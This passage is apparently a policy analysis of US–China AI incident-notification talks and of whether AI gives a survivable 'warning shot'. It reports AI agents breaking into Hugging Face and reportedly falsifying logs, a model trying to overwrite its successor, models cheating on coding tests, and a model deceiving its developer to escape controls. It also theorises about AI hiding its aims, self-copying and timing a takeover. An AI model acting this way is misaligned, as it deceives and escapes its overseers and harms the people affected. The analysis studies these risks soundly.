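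The Lima agreement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The 2026 understanding covers far more but so far rests on one official's television interview. The Lima agreement also shows that the subject could reach the agenda without an incident. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian article relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that no formal talks followed the 2024 agreement, and that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did not mention AI's role in nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen. Some Chinese researchers fear that AI will help American forces find and destroy China's missiles, which gives China a reason to want the subject discussed but also a reason to avoid revealing how its own forces work.

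Claims that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" come from Trump. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least some minimum limits, according to Zhang (2026), in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Asked what the minimum was, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions. *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that he also told Fox News the two countries would work together on reasonable rules. The Chinese account contains no agreed limits, so "minimum guardrails" describes at most a shared attitude.

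During the same summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but added that people had to watch it carefully. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. The two leaders differ most over who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, as its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Washington prefers to deal with Beijing alone. A bilateral channel suits the American position and does not prevent China from seeking a central role for the UN.

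### Tighter chip controls

While the two governments were preparing to talk about safety, Washington made it harder for China to build advanced AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, where they had been able to rent computing power they could not buy. The next day Beijing warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who wanted Washington to remove the "negative factors" it had introduced.

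On the same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). So between the September and November summits, the United States reached a more concrete AI agreement with friendly countries than it had with China.

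Experts disagree about whether the chip export controls damage the safety talks. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* sets out both views. Bessent argues that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

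Events so far support Triolo less than he might have expected, because the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new restrictions and Xi still called for cooperation on safety. But Washington and Beijing have agreed only to steps that require little of either country. Mallaby's bargain would be needed only for an agreement that limits what either country builds, and talks on that would have to cover the controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump feels free to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. If Chan is right, another incident could speed up the talks, but a Chinese advance could just as easily end them.

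### Drafts already on the shelf

Negotiators in 1986 had guidelines to copy. Several texts exist for AI, but most either call for much more than a warning or apply within only one country.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitors those above $10^{22}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered and inspected facility, and certain research would be illegal. The limit on training runs is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took in 2022, which outside estimates put at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The institute says the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

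An earlier text by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, from 2023, has the same central rule, a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model. It adds emergency response plans, whistleblower protection, new communication channels between governments and negotiations on an agency to enforce the cap. Only the communication channels resemble anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures called for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but left negotiators to decide what those lines should be.

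The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the one binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it that month. The convention commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it excludes national defence. China did not take part in the negotiations. The convention would not have required anyone to warn Hugging Face or Australia.

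Incident reporting has advanced further within individual jurisdictions than internationally. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve actual harm, usually death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack might qualify as the fourth kind because the agents reportedly falsified logs, but this is open to dispute.

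The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has tighter deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The format could let countries compare reports, but it doesn't require anyone to send one.

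A short international text about warnings alone, comparable to the IAEA guidelines of 1985, would draw on all of these, taking its deadlines from the EU code and its list of information from the OECD format. It would still need a threshold for when to notify a foreign government. None of these sources contains one, and the drafters of the 1986 convention never clearly defined theirs.

### The incidents against the yardstick

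The incidents succeeded in drawing attention. They led the heads of rival companies to agree publicly that development should slow, and they made an AI hotline a topic for presidents. But some of that attention had other causes. ChinaTechNews dates the height of the alarm to September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A resignation fits Kingdon's broad idea of a focusing event better than Birkland's narrow one.

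The White House accord is signed but has no legal force, and it covers only companies in one country. The US–China channel is set out in two separate statements. Companies made most of the changes in behaviour, and those that paused voluntarily can resume when they choose. No public evidence shows that either government has restrained its own country's AI development because of the incidents, and the American chip rules restrain only China's.

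The Option Space proposes five conditions, which fit this result fairly well. Attribution was unusually clear, because OpenAI identified its own agents within nine days of the attack's start. The nuclear hotline and its many successors provided a ready solution for the channel. The other conditions were weaker. No institution could do for AI what the IAEA did in 1986, so the presidents' summits and a trade channel were used instead. Trump and Xi were on good terms but opposed each other on global rules.

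Harm across borders was the weakest of the five. The best-known victim was an American company, and the foreign government known to have been affected was Australia's, an ally of the United States. No public report describes American agents accidentally breaking into Chinese systems, or the reverse. This makes 2026 look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. As after Three Mile Island, governments have stopped short of a treaty.

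### Waiting for the channel to work

VOA asked specialists what a working channel would need. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and each would need technical staff to handle the reports. He thinks the channel could stay useful during tension if it protects sensitive information. In his view, a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

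The choice between these thresholds would determine whether the channel covers events like those of 2026. Triolo's threshold would have required a warning about the attack on Hugging Face, but Chan's probably wouldn't have. Neither would have helped Australia, because the channel, unlike the 1986 notification convention, connects only the United States and China. The drawback of a lower threshold is that it would oblige each government to tell its main rival about failures in its most valuable technology.

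The strongest argument for the channel is that it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The CIA's analysts considered a similar problem in 1961, that of a stray missile. Agents are a harder case, because a missile can be tracked to its launcher, while officials may need days to learn whether an agent acted on anyone's orders. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that the agents were its own.

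As of 19 November, The Straits Times reported that the United States and China had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. This is weaker than September's promise to "establish" a channel, though the wording is the newspaper's and not the governments'. The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session. Military contacts have been more regular. The two armed forces' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives officials another date to work towards.

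In early December the two governments quarreled over AI again. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter the systems of several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and the suspected hacking would be an attack. A channel for incidents is much less useful for attacks, because a government that ordered a break-in has no reason to report it, and one that did not can only deny it, as a guilty government would also do.

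## Whether AI would give a survivable warning in time

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, and people were able to stop them and find out what had happened. Some researchers think later systems could cause a catastrophe that humanity would not survive. Governments could not respond to such an event with new rules, as they did after Chernobyl, so a useful warning would have to come from a smaller event, early enough for people to act on it.

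People who debate whether this will happen don't always mean the same thing by a warning shot. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined one as "some event that causes a substantial fraction of the relevant human actors" to worry much more about existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival. By that definition an event that everyone ignores is not a warning shot, however much it revealed. It is clearer to count such an event whether or not anyone reacts, and then to ask four separate questions about it:

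1. Does such an event come before the catastrophe?
2. Do the people who could act on it recognise what it shows?
3. Is there enough lead time between the warning and the moment by which protection must be in place?
4. Is the response adequate?

A warning helps only if the answer to all four questions is yes. COVID-19 showed that a worse pandemic was possible. Governments recognised this and had years to respond, but they still have no pandemic treaty in force.

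### The chance of a warning in time

A simple model can combine the questions about order and lead time. Suppose that warnings arrive at random at an average rate of $w$ a year, and that a catastrophe arrives at random, independently of the warnings, at a rate of $c$ a year. The probability density of the first warning arriving at time $t$ is $we^{-wt}$. The chance that no catastrophe happens until at least $T$ years after that is $e^{-c(t+T)}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible $t$ gives the chance of a warning at least $T$ years ahead:

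$$P = \int_0^\infty w e^{-wt}\, e^{-c(t+T)}\, dt = \frac{w}{w+c}\, e^{-cT}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a warning comes first. The exponential is the chance that the next $T$ years then pass without a catastrophe.

Nobody has measured either rate, so any numbers are assumptions. Let $w$ be 0.5 per year, or one warning every two years on average, and let $c$ be 0.1 per year, or one catastrophe every ten years on average. If people recognise only one warning in five, the rate of recognised warnings falls to 0.1 per year.

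| Lead time needed | People recognise every warning | People recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 80% | 48% |
| 1 year | 75% | 45% |
| 3 years | 62% | 37% |
| 65 months | 48% | 29% |

Governments took five months to adopt the Chernobyl conventions and 65 months to adopt the pandemic agreement.

With these rates, recognising more warnings helps more than responding faster. If people need three years to respond and recognise one warning in five, they have a 37 percent chance of responding in time. Cutting the response time to one year raises the chance to 45 percent, but recognising two warnings in five raises it to 49 percent.

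The same method can account for whether people respond adequately. If they respond adequately to three in ten of the warnings they recognise, useful warnings arrive at a rate of 0.03 a year, and the chance of getting one at least three years ahead is 17 percent. This assumes that after a failed response people can try again at the next warning.

### Where the model breaks down

The model keeps both rates constant, but the risk from AI probably rises as systems become more capable. If warnings become more frequent at the same pace, the order of events is unaffected but the lead time shrinks. Suppose that both rates start at the values above and double every year. The formula becomes

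$$P = \frac{w}{w+2^T c}\, e^{-c(2^T-1)/\ln 2}.$$

The chance of at least a year's warning falls from 75 to 62 percent, and the chance of at least three years' warning falls from 62 to 14 percent. The catastrophe may follow soon after the first warning.

A rising risk can also make adequate notice more likely. If warnings arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year from the start but systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe for the first five years, the chance of three years' notice is 94 percent. The chance of adequate notice therefore depends heavily on whether alarming behaviour begins well before systems can do irreversible harm, or only at about the same time.

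The model also assumes that warnings and catastrophe are independent, although both depend on what the systems are like. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, dangerous systems are clumsy, and the annual rates are 0.95 for warnings and 0.02 for catastrophe. In the other, they hide their aims, and the rates are 0.05 and 0.18. The average rates are still 0.5 and 0.1, but the chance of a warning at least three years before catastrophe is 92 percent in the first case and only 13 percent in the second, where catastrophe is more likely.

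A lack of warnings would then be a bad sign. After five years with neither a warning nor a catastrophe, the probability of the secretive case would rise from one half to about 98 percent. In reality there is a third possibility, that the systems are harmless, which would explain the lack of warnings just as well. An observer therefore can't tell from this alone whether to relax.

### Reasons to expect warnings

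AI developers release their systems in steps, and weaker systems make mistakes first. The systems' abilities are also uneven, so one that writes excellent code may be poor at predicting how people will react. Such a system could do serious harm without getting away with it. Laboratory tests had produced alarming behaviour by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list several examples in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems, and a version of OpenAI's o1 tried to overwrite the model due to succeed it. The incidents of 2026 took place on other organisations' real computers.

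Large-scale use of AI also makes warnings more likely. A failure that occurs once in ten million tasks would occur about ten times a day if AI systems carried out a hundred million tasks a day.

Overconfidence could also lead an AI system to act too early. Suppose that 100 AI systems pursue power their makers never meant them to have, and that each would need ten years of preparation to succeed. Their estimates of the time they need are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest of the 100 estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, or about five years, so the first system acts with half the preparation it needs and probably fails in public. This resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. With only three systems, the first would act after about 8.3 years.

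The result weakens if the systems share errors, as copies of one model might. If the correlation between their estimates is 0.9, the first of the 100 systems acts after about 8.4 years. Copies may also act together, as about 700 agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Some systems might act early even if they judged their chances accurately. Developers often replace their models, and a system about to be replaced by one with different goals has little to gain by waiting.

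*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a blog post from July 2026, predicts some warning because it expects gradual progress. It compares two well-known AI takeover stories. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous in a sudden leap. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a chain of ever more capable systems spreads through companies and security agencies. The post describes the chain as more realistic than the leap and doesn't rule it out, but says "we should be able to see some warning signs" if the world is heading that way. A reader who agreed that the chain was more likely replied that nobody can fully rule out the leap.

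### Reasons to expect none

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write. Such an AI would have reason to behave well until it was sure of winning, because people would shut it down after a failed attempt.

This argument depends on the order in which abilities develop. A system would need to take control, hide its aims, and judge whether an attempt would succeed. If it can hide and judge before it can take control, its first serious attempt succeeds, and no failed attempt comes earlier as a warning. This could happen even if each ability improved gradually.

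Critics doubt that an AI system with hidden aims would conceal them until it was too late to respond. Such a system would have reasons to deceive people about many things besides world domination, and some systems would do it badly and get caught. Developers might also discover the deception during training, before anyone was harmed. But if they train away the deception they find, they could remove hundreds of clumsy cases and leave a few that are harder to detect.

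A sudden leap in AI ability would leave even less time. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a creature a tenth of the way from the early primates to humans did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. Likewise, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence may not cause a smaller disaster that could serve as a warning.

People could also lose the ability to stop a system long before it harmed them, for example if it had copied itself onto computers they didn't control, or if they depended on it so heavily that switching it off seemed unbearable. If that happened two years before the visible catastrophe, people who needed three years to respond would need a warning five years ahead. In the example with constant rates, the chance of a warning in time would fall from 62 percent to 51 percent.

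Some warnings had clearly arrived by October 2026, which counts against anyone who expected none. It counts much less against Yudkowsky and Soares, who answer "Maybe" to whether warning shots will come and expect any that do to involve much weaker systems and be hard to interpret. They disagree with the optimists mostly about whether people would recognize a warning.

### How people read Sydney

An early test came in February 2023, when Microsoft let some people try a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and called them liars. It told one user it loved him, and argued when he said he loved his wife. *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, a blog post written at the time, answered "yes and no" to whether these were the first signs of the dangers its author feared. The author guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind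 of story from its training and had not developed goals of its own, but added that acting out a story could be dangerous too.

Microsoft changed the chatbot, and the episode became a joke. People made memes about Sydney and set its words to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew a pessimistic lesson in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who isn't already worried can call it a minor bug. People who say they will worry once they see a warning shot are therefore not committing to worry about any particular event.

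Gwern adds that early attempts at deception will look amateurish, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Adults laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow up into normal moral adults, but nobody knows that AI will turn out well. Companies then patch the behaviour, users get used to it, and the lack of harm makes the worry seem exaggerated. People in the near-miss experiments reasoned this way when they sent a rover through another storm. Meanwhile the cause remains. Later models learned about Sydney from articles and posts on the web, and users reported similar behaviour from some of them, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

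Gwern goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots. Few people laughed at the incidents of 2026, which had real victims, and two leading companies paused some of their work. But this reaction came after more than three years of increasingly strange behaviour by AI systems.

Gradual change is hard to notice. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues on climate change, people felt more urgency when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a curve of rising temperatures. AI progress is more like the temperature curve, because new models arrive every few weeks and each is slightly more capable than the last.

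### Which disasters would count against AI

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) proposes eight conditions for a warning to lead to restraint. The event has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy has to be ready. The essay applies the first seven conditions to several kinds of event and leaves out the last because it depends little on the event.

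| Event | In its favour as a warning | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help | Frightening, sudden and unexpected | Investigators may never trace it to AI, and people would want AI to help find treatments |
| A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies | People feel the effects, and traces of AI may be easy to find | Such attacks are familiar, and governments may respond by buying AI for defence |
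| Armed robots confronting people | The images are shocking | Their use spreads gradually, people may blame the police or the manufacturer, and armies like machines that spare soldiers |
| AI in military command | Officers see its power for themselves | Much of it is secret, and armies want more of it |
| Drones with far better software, written by AI | One drone beating ten could startle defence officials | Governments may invest more in AI to keep up |

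Two earlier cyberattacks show that visible disruption can matter more politically than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut the power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals carried out a technically simpler attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved.

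The essay concludes that an adequate warning may never come. It calls for an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI, so it counts a response that only improves defences as a failure. A government that wanted only to require incident reporting would need much less public anger. The essay also judges each kind of event separately, whereas the 2026 incidents came in a series, which may convince people whom no single event would. The point about attribution seems harder to answer, since investigators have not settled the origin of COVID-19 after more than six years.

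### Disasters as a reason to build faster

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clear AI disaster to come from a fairly weak system, and they worry that people will draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say the real danger was bad people, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, companies could say the AI was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a more intelligent one.

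Companies already make a milder version of this argument. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking operation. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* reports that Anthropic argued the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense". The argument is self-serving but may well be correct, because defenders with weak tools would struggle against attackers with strong ones. Such events therefore don't clearly favor restraint.

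Sceptics of existential risk have also said that a disaster would do little to change their minds. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 percent. They said that a run of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate only to 0.25 percent. Such a small increase is defensible because, as both the sceptics and Yudkowsky and Soares accept, a disaster caused by a weak system is poor evidence about whether a stronger one would kill everyone.

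People must also be able to find out what went wrong. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers found that it had probably started in damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what inside the model produced it. AI models' excessive flattery of users was still a problem in August 2025, months after cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

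The contrast is weaker when agents leave records. METR could reconstruct much of the July attack from the agents' messages and files, and it offered an explanation of what they were trying to do. But this account describes the agents' conduct and does not identify the kind of physical cause that NASA found.

### Preparing people beforehand

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster serves as a warning only if people know in advance what such an event would mean and what they should do about it. She imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, some families suspect murder, and by the time investigators find the true cause, most of the public has moved on. People would be less alarmed the next time because they would feel they had heard it before.

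She cites her own reaction to ChatGPT in late 2022. She had followed debates about whether machines could ever use language as people do, so she saw at once how far AI had come, and within months she left her job in another field. Millions of other people found the same chatbot useful or amusing.

This fits Birkland's finding that rival explanations appear after an event, and Kingdon's point that proposals must exist before the problem arrives. It also suggests a practical test for campaigners: whether they could explain an AI disaster to a stranger within a day or two of it happening. Research on news coverage, notably by Shanto Iyengar, distinguishes stories about a single case from stories about a wider problem. If the first reports describe one bad model or one careless company, campaigners will struggle to make people see a wider problem.

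Preparation may be harder than it was for earlier dangers. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether societies can still hear warnings as they once did, and its first reason for doubt is the state of the information environment. People who disagree about what happened are unlikely to draw the same lesson from it.

Preparing an explanation in advance also has a weakness, because the people who do it have usually decided what the event will prove. People who already want to halt AI development will see almost any accident as a reason to do so, and the public may come to discount their warnings.

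### Acting without a disaster

Some people who worry about AI argue that politicians could be persuaded to act before an AI accident kills anyone. Politicians could safely wait for an oil spill or plane crash before acting, because the victims would be other people. But the first serious AI accident might kill everyone, including politicians, and no smaller accident may come first. A politician who understood this would treat AI like a likely war with a rival power. On this view the obstacle is inattention, which mild incidents, open letters and patient explanation could overcome.

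Supporters compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. After 1945 both superpowers also said they wanted to abolish them. But foresight had led governments to build the bomb, because American leaders feared that Germany would build it first. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, the talks failed, and Moscow tested its own bomb in 1949. Foresight did lead governments to act urgently without a disaster, but they raced to build weapons.

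Better support comes from agreements that governments reached before any harm occurred, such as the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, or the decision in May 2026 to hold American–Chinese talks on AI. These required governments to give up much less than a halt to AI development would. Critics also argue that most people don't change their minds about danger through reasoning and need a visceral experience. Some of these critics think realistic scenarios, films or even video games could have that effect without any victims.

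One clear advantage of the counter-theory is that, unlike a plan that relies on warnings, it still works if no warning ever comes.

### Secrecy, races and bad rules

The response to a shock can also discourage later warnings. The companies most likely to discover dangerous AI behaviour are the ones that would suffer most from disclosing it. If governments respond to a candid report with fines or a shutdown, the next company may keep quiet, and outsiders will see fewer warnings even though as many occur. OpenAI's admission in July 2026 did the company some harm by leading to a Senate inquiry.

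After an AI disaster, a government could also decide that it can't let a rival have the stronger systems, and race to build them first. In the example with constant rates, a race that doubled the yearly risk after the first warning would cut the chance of three safe years from 62 percent to 46 percent. If the warning instead made developers more careful and halved the risk, the chance would be 72 percent. A ban in a single country would stop the developers its government can reach while others carried on abroad or in secret, so powerful AI might arrive later but be built by less careful developers.

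Some rules could create dangers of their own. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* warns of a future in which either AI or a small unelected group controls humanity. It expresses concern about measures that reduce competition between AI companies or keep advanced AI for a chosen few, and argues that restrictions should address "specific measurable risks", not hypothetical ones. This position depends on AI progressing gradually, as the piece predicts. If progress is gradual, such restrictions may be enough and would limit freedom far less than broader ones, but they will come too late if the worst danger gives no measurable sign before it strikes.

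Yudkowsky and Soares cite the aftermath of 11 September 2001 as a precedent for a strong response to a small AI disaster. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, and they used the attacks to do it. Politicians who had already decided to ban superintelligence could similarly use an accident involving a much weaker AI. But the invasion of Iraq is also a reason to be wary of this approach, because it shows that a shock gives power to whoever is ready, whether or not their plan suits the problem.

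Their other precedent is the failure to ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts worried about research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. In August 2025 they found that the research was continuing largely without restriction around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They suspect that the dispute over the pandemic's origin has made a ban harder to achieve.

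### The objection to hoping for harm

People who despair of persuading governments sometimes say they hope for a warning shot. Elmore finds this callous, because AI safety work is meant to prevent such disasters, and a disaster that prompts governments to act still kills people. Someone who believes a few thousand deaths would save billions may also be tempted to neglect a danger they could reduce, or to exaggerate an ambiguous result. If others found out, they would have reason to distrust the next warning.

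Hoping for a warning also encourages people to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares, who rate the danger higher than almost anyone else does, advise against "doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe". Elmore believes campaigners should do the same work whether or not a disaster comes, since only people who already understand the danger will recognise a warning.

Some of her readers replied that expecting sudden openings does change what sensible campaigners would do. Campaigners would keep finished proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials before asking them for anything, and avoid statements that would damage their credibility now but sound reasonable after an accident. These readers also suggested hoping for a "window of opportunity" instead, since an election or a striking scientific result can open one without hurting anybody.

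*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposed treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. A finished text saves drafting time, but governments would still have to negotiate who inspects whose computers. The Americans and Soviets could not agree on inspections even in the months after the Cuban missile crisis. A treaty this demanding would probably need years of lead time, whereas a short agreement to report incidents might need only months.
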